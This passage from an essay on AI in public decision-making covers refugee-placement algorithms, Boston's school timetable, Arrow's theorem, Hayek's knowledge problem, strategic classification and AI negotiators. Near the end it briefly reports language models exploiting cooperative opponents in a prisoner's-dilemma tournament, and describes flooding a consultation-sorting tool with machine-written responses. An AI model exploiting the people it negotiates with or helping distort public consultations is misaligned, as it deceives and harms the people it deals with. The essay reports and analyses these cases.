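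Between January 2020 and June 2023, SEM randomly assigned about 2,000 cases (mostly individuals, some families) to receive either the algorithm's recommendation or a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received. Officers could overrule the recommendation but followed it in about 97% of cases. The two groups had separate but identical sets of places, so the algorithm could not succeed just by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

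| Outcome | Without the algorithm | Gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| The same, for placements in 2022–2023 only | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 |
| At least one adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.10 to 9.25 |
| At least one adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.50 to 9.64 |

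The top row shows the outcome the researchers registered as their main one before they received the employment data. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and they did not plan the other three comparisons in advance. They also built the tool they were testing. Still, the random assignment, blinding and official employment records make this much stronger evidence than the tax policy simulations.

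The benefit was smaller than the earlier work had predicted. On the closest comparable measure, individual employment after three years, the gain was 4.6 points instead of 11. The researchers could detect no effect among refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the models had learned from the labour market before the pandemic. They also blame SEM's constraints. Cantons must take refugees roughly in proportion to their population, and several national groups must be spread in the same proportions. The algorithm therefore could not send more French speakers to French-speaking cantons if that upset the balance of nationalities, although earlier Swiss research found that a language match more than doubled employment over five years. The quotas probably kept some refugees out of work, though sharing the burden fairly between cantons may justify them.

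The objective leaves out much that matters to refugees. SEM chose the share of months in work as the target, and the procedure normally ignores where people want to live. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023) quotes the responsible Swiss minister, Beat Jans, on the expected benefits of higher employment and lower welfare costs. Bansak and Hainmueller's team estimate that the government gains about 27 francs for each franc of running costs, a figure that excludes development costs and the wages refugees keep. Researchers at MZES, a social research centre in Mannheim, are using simulations of Germany to examine whether optimising only for jobs could harm social integration. The 2018 paper suggested a weighted average of predicted employment and refugees' own preferences as one remedy, but someone would still have to choose the weight.

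### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, an optimiser produced a timetable that met the school district's stated aims, but the district withdrew it 16 days after approving it. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because research links sleep to better results, and younger children to finish earlier. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote software to plan school times and bus routes together.

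The School Committee approved the result on 6 December 2017, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The plan would raise the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94% and cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that it also spread the favourable start times equally across the main racial and ethnic groups. But it changed the times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more.

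Many parents were furious. The plan moved many elementary schools to earlier start times to keep bus costs down, and parents complained that they would have to pay for more after-school care, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). One father told reporters that a 2 p.m. finish would make it very hard for his wife to return to work, according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan. In a letter quoted in Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, he maintained that the new times would improve results but admitted that they disrupted families more than the district had intended.

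The search was probably not at fault, because an objective function can include disruption. It could, for example, add a penalty for every hour a school's start time moves, and a large enough penalty would leave most start times unchanged. If the planners did count disruption, they gave it less weight than the parents did. The district kept using the MIT team's software for bus routes, where the aims were much less controversial. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the software cut the bus fleet by 7% in 2017. This saved nearly $5 million a year, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*, and a planning job that had taken ten people more than 3,000 hours now took about half an hour.

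The protest does not prove that the old timetable was better. Chang pointed out that it still contained "institutional inequities", and families who would have gained from the change had less reason to demonstrate than those who would have lost. Protest shows that some people object strongly, but it is a poor measure of the total harm or of who bears it.

### When a good score is not a good result

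Even an objective that everyone accepts can mislead. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. One reason is that people change their behaviour to score well, but a measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it. Suppose forty plots would all give an average journey of 15 minutes, and the estimates are wrong by up to three minutes in either direction. The optimiser will choose the plot with the lowest estimate, probably about 12 minutes, even though it is no better than the others. Searching more plots makes a large underestimate more likely.

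In the Swiss trial, the share of cases in which somebody had a permanent contract after three years rose by 4.5 points. This is somewhat reassuring, because the algorithm's target counted any month with a job and so could have steered people towards places with plenty of brief, insecure work. The researchers could establish this only because they also measured outcomes that the algorithm was not trying to improve. On the target itself, the trial measured a gain of 3.9 points among the 2022–2023 arrivals, more than the 3.0 the model had predicted.

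Many policies also have several purposes, which no single measure captures. Bello y Villarino's *A Tale of Two Automated States* describes a computer model of Barcelona that reportedly found almost no improvement in air quality from the city's "superilles", groups of blocks with restricted traffic. Cleaner air was one of the scheme's main purposes. An optimiser with air quality as its only objective would presumably reject the scheme, but a resident who wants a quiet street where children can play might reasonably keep it.

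### How optimisation can hide discretion

Administrative law governs how public authorities make decisions and gives people ways to challenge an official's use of discretion. Bello y Villarino, a legal scholar, thinks it can cope fairly well with software that applies an existing policy to individuals. Someone who is refused a benefit can appeal, and a tribunal can compare the software's answer with what an official should have decided. Software that helps design the policy is harder to challenge because no official could have done the calculation, so a tribunal has nothing to compare the result with.

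Optimisation could, in principle, make government more accountable. A minister can approve a clinic without saying how much the village matters, but the software requires a number, and a court or a journalist can ask for it. But officials may not disclose it. They could also try one respectable objective after another until the software recommends the site they already wanted, a form of cheating that Bello y Villarino mentions. The final formula would then appear to be the reason for a decision they had already made.

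Officials can also retain discretion through undocumented settings. Switzerland's regular system for distributing asylum seekers, which is separate from the algorithm in the trial, proposes a canton for each person. *Statistische Analyse Asylverteilung* (2024), an expert report published by the Swiss Parliament, found that SEM staff could adjust or override parameters that affected both the proposal and the final placement. The documentation SEM supplied omitted several of these parameters and the values staff had chosen. The report does not allege misuse, but an outsider could not have reconstructed from those documents alone how the system reached its proposals.

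Strict constraints can also hide choices from ministers. Suppose, to adapt an example from Bello y Villarino with invented numbers, that one school policy would raise every pupil's results by 10%, while another would raise rich pupils' results by 5% and poor pupils' by 7%. Software allowed to recommend only policies that narrow the gap would show the minister only the second, although every pupil would do better under the first. Bello y Villarino would have the software show both and mark the first as breaking the rule on inequality. The minister could then choose the first and narrow the gap by other means, such as extra teaching for poorer pupils.

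### Menus, published weights and elected bodies

One way to return the choice to people is to ask the software for a list of options instead of a single best one. It can safely remove any option that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody. If a fourth clinic site, D, is 20 minutes from the town and 35 from the village, it can be removed because B is better for both groups. A, B and C remain, because each is better than the others for one group or offers a compromise between them. A search that used weights alone would never have found C, which may be the site the two groups could agree on.

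When there are many aims, menus become too long to use easily, because almost every option is best at something. Somebody has to shorten the list, and that person gains the same influence as the official who cut forty plots to three. Separate menus can also conflict. In another of Bello y Villarino's examples, one system recommends how much a tax authority should spend on fraud checks and another how much on publicity, but the two amounts together exceed the budget.

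Publishing the weights makes them easier to challenge, and often people need not agree on an exact value. The councillors choosing between A and B only have to decide whether a villager's minute should count for more or less than three of a townsperson's. A councillor who favours a weight of 5 and one who favours 10 can both vote for B. A report that gives this threshold is more useful than one that names A as the optimum, because councillors can see which disagreement affects the choice.

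Elected bodies are the obvious candidates to set the weights, within constitutional limits. If they do so before anyone sees the results, officials will find it harder to choose weights that produce the site they already favour. But Boston's experience suggests that people may not know what they think of an objective until they see when their own child has to be at school. A council could set provisional weights, publish the results, and then revise the weights in public, giving its reasons.

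In a related proposal, Bello y Villarino argues that policymakers who depart from a system's recommendation should explain their decision in more detail than usual, run their preferred policy through the same system and normally publish the results. He would apply this rule only to systems that had made reliable predictions in real conditions for several years. The rule would expose weak excuses, but it would also make the recommendation the default and so give more power to whoever set the objective. Requiring equally detailed reasons for accepting a recommendation would reduce this bias, but would also add paperwork.

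Elections do not guarantee fair weights, either. Karten and colleagues let their simulated workers vote for the planner, and in a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. A simulation with three chatbots is weak evidence about democracy, but the same problem could arise with the clinic. The town has nine times as many voters as the village, so its councillors may see no reason to set w above 1. A legal maximum on travel time would protect the villagers better than a weight that the majority can change.

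### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Software can't always avoid the argument over weights by combining everyone's rankings of the sites, because majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three equal groups of residents rank the sites A–C–B, C–B–A and B–A–C, from best to worst. Two of the three groups prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so whichever site is chosen, a majority prefers another.

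The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He asked that such a rule meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
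- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all three. A more powerful computer cannot find one, and a parliament cannot either.

The theorem does not show that public choices are arbitrary or that all voting rules are equally bad. It does not apply to a choice between two sites, where a simple majority vote meets all the conditions. Majority voting can also work with more sites when opinions follow a pattern. For example, if the sites lie along one road and everybody prefers those closer to home, majority preferences will not form a cycle.

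Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, while an objective function can use more information. Total travel time puts any number of sites in a consistent order because it counts how many minutes each person would lose. But adding a villager's minutes to a townsperson's requires a value for w, which cannot be derived from the travel times.

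## Whether a centre with AI can decide better than people on the spot

Even if everyone agreed on an objective, someone would still have to decide whether a ministry should apply it to the whole country or each district should apply it locally. A ministry can optimise the whole system because it can choose for all the districts together, but a district office knows things about its area that the ministry does not. AI could give the ministry more of that local knowledge, though district offices can use AI too.

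### How sensible local choices can add up to a worse total

Suppose two neighbouring districts can each fund one new service. A walk-in clinic would save a district's own residents 10,000 hours of travel and waiting a year and do nothing for the neighbours. A specialist unit, for eye surgery in one district or dialysis in the other, would save the district's own residents 8,000 hours a year and the neighbours 5,000.

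| What the districts build | Hours saved in district 1 | Hours saved in district 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinics | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A specialist unit in district 1, a clinic in district 2 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| Two specialist units | 13,000 | 13,000 | 26,000 |

A district that counts only its own residents saves 2,000 more hours by building a clinic, whatever its neighbour does. Both districts therefore build clinics and, although neither has miscalculated, both end up worse off than if both had built specialist units.

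A ministry that plans for both districts would order two specialist units. The two districts could also arrange this fairly easily by signing an agreement. But forty districts form 780 pairs, while a ministry would need only forty conversations, one with each district.

The ministry's plan is based on neighbours gaining 5,000 hours from each specialist unit. If the road between the districts floods every winter, they might gain only 1,000. Two units would then save 18,000 hours in total, less than the two clinics would. The ministry's order improves on the local choices only if neighbours gain more than 2,000 hours from each unit, and people who work in the districts are the most likely to know whether the road floods.

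### The socialist calculation debate

Economists argued about this problem on the scale of a whole economy from the 1920s to the 1940s. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that a state that owned all the factories and machines would have no genuine market prices for them, and so could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a socialist state could use prices too. In Lange's version, as Henderson describes it in a short biography, a central planning board sets prices for major industries, raising a price when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus. The board does not need to know every factory's costs, because it can adjust prices by watching for shortages and surpluses.

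Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that economists who favoured planning had assumed away its hardest part, which is gathering the facts. One mind with all the relevant facts could find the best plan by logic, but the facts are scattered among millions of people, and many concern "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey these facts, which change daily, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. He concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide.

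Hayek did not think local knowledge was enough, however. The person on the spot also needs to know how urgently others want the same resources. In a market, prices convey this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A district health office has no price to show what its dialysis unit would be worth to people in the next district. In public services, Hayek's objection to central planning is therefore stronger than his remedy, which relies on prices.

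According to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987), Lange promised Hayek a reply in 1940 but took a quarter of a century to give one. Kowalik suspects that Lange was moving towards a mixed economy in the meantime. In the reply, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he would now ask "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. He described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts for consumer goods.

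### Project Cybersyn

In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government under Salvador Allende tried to manage industry with a computer. Project Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed, linked state-run firms by telex to a computer in Santiago. Software checked production figures for anything unusual, and the system was designed to give a factory time to fix a problem before alerting a higher level. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to locate shortages and redirect the trucks that were still running.

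The project is a poor test of Lange's idea, although Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents it as a successor to that idea. Nobody used the computer to solve equations for the whole economy, and the military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete. The strike does suggest that a centre with fast reports can coordinate better in an emergency. The telex machines probably helped most, by letting people in different places tell one another what they knew.

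### What more computing power leaves unsolved

The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners' computers had become powerful enough. In her Knowledge Problem essay *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling answers that the question rests on a misreading of Hayek, because the difficulty is obtaining the knowledge in the first place. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't easily express it. Most cyclists, for instance, cannot explain how they keep their balance. Hayek did not use the word "tacit" in 1945, but much of the knowledge he described was of this kind.

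Other knowledge does not exist until people face a choice. Kiesling doubts she could say in advance what she would pay for a can of sparkling water, because it depends on whether she is at an airport with a free water fountain or has just walked five miles in the sun. Residents may not know whether they would use a clinic at ten at night until one is open then.

AI would make some of this knowledge easier for a ministry to obtain than the rest. A ministry could learn about the flooded road from satellite images or bus delays, without anyone reporting it. It might also capture some of an experienced nurse's tacit skill by training a model on many of her decisions, even if she cannot explain them. But no model can retrieve a preference that nobody has formed yet, as in the case of the late-night clinic. The district office doesn't know that preference either, so both it and the ministry would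 have to try the clinic and see, though the local office may notice sooner if the waiting room is empty.

### A headquarters and two managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) contains the most explicit model of how AI could favour the centre. In the model, a company such as a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can make efforts that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Whoever owns a café decides everything the contract leaves open. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether ownership by headquarters or by the managers produces more surplus (revenue minus the cost of effort).

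The answer depends on how much effort each arrangement encourages. People bear the full burden of their own effort but receive only part of the proceeds, so they tend to do too little. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds to the business over every order in which they could join. It assumes that the two managers cannot form a business without headquarters. A manager's reward for extra effort is then one-third of what the effort adds to the whole company, plus one-sixth of what it adds in partnership with headquarters, plus half of what it adds when the manager works alone.

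The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures the benefit of running the cafés together. If λ is 2, extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés as when it directs only one. The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could achieve without headquarters.

Let v be the value that a manager's extra effort adds in partnership with headquarters when only that manager's café is involved. The share that comes from the whole company is the same under both arrangements, so the comparison depends on the rest of the manager's reward:

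- If headquarters owns both cafés, it is λv/6. A manager without a café can achieve nothing alone.
- If each manager owns a café, it is v/6 + αv/2.

The reward is larger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α, a threshold of 1.6 when α is 0.2 and 2.5 when α is 0.5. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés, so above the threshold central ownership encourages more effort overall and yields more surplus.

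With λ at 2, central ownership is certain to do better in the first case but not in the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still do better in the second case if extra effort by headquarters outweighs what the managers no longer do.

Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, the second café adds nothing, so the multiplier λ drops out of that manager's reward. The manager then gets v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, so local ownership is better however large λ is, as long as a manager can achieve anything alone. This is a formal version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot.

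AI enters the model in two ways. If it turns the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again. This removes the guarantee that local ownership is better, but central ownership still has to win on the numbers. AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can handle. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, the sufficient condition for identical managers becomes

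λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.2 if headquarters can process two cafés, 2.5 if it can process five and 1.2 if it can process all ten. The formula uses the same λ however many cafés headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. If most of the benefit comes from coordinating a few neighbouring cafés, extra capacity is worth less than the formula implies.

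Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local. People still have an advantage in rare cases with little data and in reading a face or a voice. Messages take time to travel, and laws may require a human decision on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink, but they are writing about AI that can do all the cognitive work people can, so their forecast is a weaker guide to the systems ministries use now.

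Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each one stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That figure is less relevant, because a large company can let its branches make many decisions. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

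Centralisation can also increase the total surplus while leaving local people with less. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler and a retailer. As long as each has knowledge the other needs, they split a surplus of 3/16 equally. Once the wholesaler can infer local demand from data, it pays the retailer only enough to cover the cost of the work. The surplus rises by a third, to 1/4, and the wholesaler gets all of it.

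### Knowledge also flows outwards

The economist Avi Goldfarb, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks AI could just as well push decisions away from the centre. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge of its own, for example about marketing and supply chains, while the company manual already covers much of the local work. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters available to everyone, a local restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock without belonging to a chain.

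His second argument is that AI lets one person do work that once required a department. He cites an experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, this would mean that AI raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.5, which could cancel the effect of better coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that knowledge can flow from headquarters to the branches, but think centralisation will still be more attractive where branches depend heavily on one another.

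Goldfarb also expects access to AI to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of US adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. More recent data support him only in part, because AI use is spreading but has so far been most common among people who already have authority. Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, but it was in the low 40s among senior leaders and only in the low 20s among employees who manage nobody. These figures do not show whether people with authority also use AI to take decisions away from others.

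### The ambassador and the nurse

Earlier technologies moved some decisions to the centre and others to people on the spot. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes technology that makes information easier to find from technology that makes it easier to contact other people. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make decisions about war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, but fast communication ended that. Nurses, by contrast, gained authority when they could look up information they once had to get from a doctor.

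An employee with a problem can either learn the answer or ask a superior. In theory, employees handle more problems themselves when learning gets easier, and leave more decisions to their boss when asking gets easier. Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more say over decisions such as investment and hiring in firms that used enterprise resource planning, software that combines data on orders, stocks and finance. Production workers had more control over their tasks and pace where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with an internal data network.

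A correlation like this could arise because firms that already trust their managers buy different software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from the German town where the leading planning-software company was founded, since firms nearby were more likely to have the software. For internal networks, they used differences in telecoms costs caused by national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results. But the study covered factories rather than ministries, and it predates today's AI.

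AI can work as either kind of technology. A model that helps a district nurse diagnose a rash makes an answer easier to find, so the nurse can make more decisions. If the same model sends the ministry a summary of every consultation, it makes the nurse's work easier to supervise from the capital. Whether AI shifts decisions toward the nurse or the ministry depends less on what the model can do than on who receives its output and who may act on it.

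Recent papers on AI and organisations are mostly theoretical and disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts a sustained phase of centralisation in which most jobs lose autonomy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses a formal model to show that AI can remove layers of management, leaving each remaining manager with more people to supervise. This may mean more freedom for those at the bottom or closer control from the top. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that giving every worker access to expert knowledge weakens the hierarchy only if the organisation also gives them authority to act on it. It suggests recording whether AI output goes to the worker or the supervisor, and whether workers can act on it without permission. Governments could record the same for their own offices.

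### From companies to governments

Goldfarb admits to "quibbles" about applying a model of the firm to whole political systems. Four differences between companies and governments affect whether the argument for headquarters also applies to a ministry.

A company can usually measure success in money, while voters disagree about what their government should achieve. Using Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's λ means assuming that everyone's results fit on one scale. Advocates of computer planning often assume this too. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for example, explicitly leaves aside how planners arrive at their targets. If two districts disagree about how much a minute of a villager's time should count, they won't both accept the same λ. A ministry may still be entitled to impose its own weights because a national majority elected it, but finding a larger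 surplus by computer would not give it that right.

Citizens also cannot leave as easily as customers. If a café chain's headquarters chooses the wrong menu, people eat elsewhere and falling sales reveal the error. People with a badly placed clinic mostly keep using it because the alternative is to move house. They can vote, but one clinic will hardly affect a national election that also concerns taxes and foreign policy. If local officials chose the site, residents have a better chance of voting them out in a local election.

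This dependence also distorts the test λ > 1 + 3α. In the café chain, α reflects what a manager can achieve alone, but in government it depends largely on laws and budgets. A district that raises its own taxes can do a lot without the ministry, while one that relies on annual grants can do very little. If the ministry abolished the district's taxes, α would fall and central control would pass the test more easily, even though nobody would know any more about where to put a clinic.

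The third difference is that people may not report what they know accurately, whereas in the model, knowledge that can be transferred arrives intact. Suppose two districts each expect 10,000 clinic visits, and the ministry divides money in proportion to their forecasts. If one reports 13,000 and the other reports 10,000, the first receives about 57% of the money instead of half. If both report 13,000, each still gets half, but the ministry believes that demand is 30% higher than it is. A ward sister who keeps two beds free for emergencies also has a good reason not to enter them in the system, because a distant planner might fill them.

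Companies have this problem too. In Brynjolfsson and Benzell's example, a retailer who expected to lose all bargaining power would try to keep the data from the wholesaler. AI can reduce the problem by checking forecasts against appointment records or bus tickets, which districts would find harder to falsify. This could expose waste, since local officials do not always use their private knowledge for the public's benefit. These checks help less when the district office itself keeps the records.

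Finally, people may value local self-government for its own sake. Even if the ministry's site would save residents 500 more hours a year than the council's, some would still prefer the council's because they had a say in it. Neither λ nor α measures that preference. But local control also harms some people, such as villagers whom the town can always outvote, and they might welcome a ministry's protection.

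### Paying for effects on the neighbours

A ministry can sometimes get the benefit of planning for the whole system without taking over the decision. In the example of the two districts, it could pay each district for the hours its specialist unit actually saved the neighbours. A district with a good road would expect payment for 5,000 hours on top of its own 8,000, enough to make the unit more attractive than the clinic. A district that knew about the flooding would expect payment for only 1,000 hours and would build the clinic. The ministry would not need to know about the road, because the payment would act like one of Hayek's prices.

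AI could help by estimating how many hours each treated patient had saved. But somebody would still have to decide how much money an hour is worth, and that decision would affect how the districts behave. If the payment were generous, a district might start inviting patients from neighbouring districts for treatment they did not need.

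## AI as strategic player: negotiation, crises and people who respond to the rule

A payment rule may stop working once people understand it. A district that invites patients for needless treatment, for example, is responding to the ministry's payment rule. Ice on a Belgian road, by contrast, does not respond to a forecast, so the road authority can use the same forecasting method every winter without making it less accurate.

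Some responses to a rule are regular enough to include in the calculation. In the simulated economy described earlier, the tax planner learned how agents changed their work when rates changed, and set rates accordingly. This is harder when the other side is also trying to predict the authority, as the owner of the clinic plot does. Game theorists, who study such situations mathematically, look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

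### Why an inspector should sometimes choose at random

Suppose a firm that overcharges a health authority gains 10 if nobody inspects its invoices and loses 40 if somebody does. If the authority inspects with probability p, the firm's expected gain is

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This is zero when p is 0.2 and negative above that. The authority can therefore remove the gain from cheating by inspecting at least one firm in five at random. It can announce this policy without weakening it, because no firm can predict whether it will be inspected.

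Now suppose software ranks 1,000 firms by risk and the authority inspects the top 200. The number of inspections is the same, but a firm that knows it ranks 600th can overcharge and be certain of gaining 10. A firm in the top fifth can escape inspection by splitting its bills if it learns that large, round invoices raise its score. If splitting them costs 3, the firm still gains 7 by overcharging. After a few years the top fifth may consist mostly of honest firms that never tried to lower their scores. Inspectors would find little fraud, and the authority might wrongly conclude that fraud had become rare. Brazil's Alice, which screens public purchasing for signs of fraud, would have the same weakness if suppliers learned which signs it looks for.

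Risk scores are still useful when firms differ in how much they could gain. If a firm stands to gain 40 from cheating and would still lose 40 if caught, the authority must inspect it with a probability of 0.5 to deter it. The authority should therefore inspect large contracts more often, especially as a contract's size is hard to hide. But firms with low scores must still face a real chance of inspection. Random checks also give the authority a representative sample for estimating how common cheating is, which it cannot get by inspecting only high scorers.

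The authority may find this policy hard to keep up. If random inspections deter everyone, inspectors find nothing, and a finance minister may ask why the authority pays for 200 fruitless visits a year. If the visits stop, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Software that draws the names each year, under a rule that officials cannot quietly change, would help the authority keep its promise to inspect.

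### When applicants study the test

Computer scientists study a similar game, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) names the players Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant knows the rule and can spend money or effort altering an application before Jury sees it. Jury wants to sort applicants by their original characteristics. Contestant wants to be accepted without spending more than acceptance is worth.

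Suppose a ministry wants to give grants to applicants who score at least 60 on a measure of need. A grant is worth 8 to each applicant, and raising the score by one point costs 1. If the ministry sets the pass mark at 60, everyone who originally scored 52 or more can reach it without spending more than the grant is worth. If it raises the pass mark to 68, only those who originally scored 60 or more can do so, and these are the applicants the ministry wanted to fund.

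Under the higher mark, however, an applicant who deserved the grant at 60 must spend its whole value to get it. The mark is also accurate only if everyone faces the same costs. If applicants without an accountant pay 2 for each point, they can afford at most four points, so the ministry will refuse such applicants who start between 60 and 63, even though they deserve the grant.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the lowest possible error when costs have a fairly simple structure. Without such a structure, the best rule can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This result covers the worst case, so a ministry may still find a good rule for its own grants,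 but it cannot count on a faster computer to do so.

The ministry could keep the rule secret, but applicants would then guess, and those who could hire a former official would guess best. Rejected applicants would also find it harder to see what to challenge. Another remedy, random audits, comes from the inspection game. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the missing lever. Suppose the pass mark stays at 60, but a cheat who is caught loses the grant and pays a penalty of 32. The temptation is strongest at 59, where a cheat spends 1 to gain 8. Auditing 17.5% of successful applicants at random would reduce the expected net gain to zero, and deserving applicants would not have to spend anything on their scores. This works only if auditors can establish the original facts and do not mistake honest errors for fraud.

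Some people respond to a rule by making real improvements. A landlord who fits alarms to raise a fire-safety score, for example, has made the building safer. Ideally, an agency would score things that are easier to improve than to fake.

### Comments, claims and appeals when both sides use AI

Until recently, a long letter to a public authority showed that somebody cared enough to write it. Language models remove most of that effort. Software such as Consult, the UK tool that sorts consultation responses by theme, can then count the letters without anyone noticing that they took less effort to write. On one question in the Scottish trial, eighty more responses raising the second most common theme would have put it first. One person with a language model could write eighty differently worded responses in an afternoon. Even if Consult sorted them all correctly, the resulting count could mislead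 the minister.

Discarding every response that appears to come from AI would be a mistake, because someone who writes poorly, or in a second language, may have used a model to express a sincere view. The authority needs to know whether a real person holds the view, so checking respondents' identities would be more useful than checking their writing style. To learn how common an opinion is, it could also survey a random sample of residents, whose results a flood of letters cannot distort.

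Benefit claims raise the same problem as the grant example. Suppose an agency's software approves claims that describe a disability in precise terms and sends vague ones for review. Claimants' AI assistants will learn to write precisely, whether or not the claim is true. The agency then learns almost nothing from the wording, but people without an assistant still have to wait for a review. The agency would do better to rely on medical or payroll records, which are harder to falsify, and to check some approved claims at random.

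Making writing easier has a clearer benefit for appeals. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly, but only 1,000 people appeal because an appeal takes days to prepare. If AI assistants raise the number of appeals to 6,000, many more of the wrongly refused will get a hearing. The agency will also have a stronger reason to decide correctly, because it can no longer expect most of its mistakes to go unchallenged.

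The hearings are the bottleneck. If the tribunal can hear 1,500 appeals a year, the queue grows by 4,500 a year, and after one year a new appellant faces a three-year wait. The agency might buy software to reject weak appeals, and appellants might then use software that makes weak appeals look strong. Both sides would spend more without making the decisions fairer. The tribunal could shorten the queue by choosing one case to settle a question that hundreds of appeals share, but it would still need people to decide the unusual cases.

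### AI negotiators

A negotiation needs the consent of both sides, unlike an appeal, which an official decides. An early AI negotiator was Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private deals that no rule obliges them to keep. Its developers reported human-level play, but Cicero was a specialised system. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Cicero's core planning came from an algorithm trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rather than from a language model alone.

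Researchers now test general-purpose language models that produce both the plan and the message. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2025 tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but two players who cooperate do better than two who do not. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models cooperated even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

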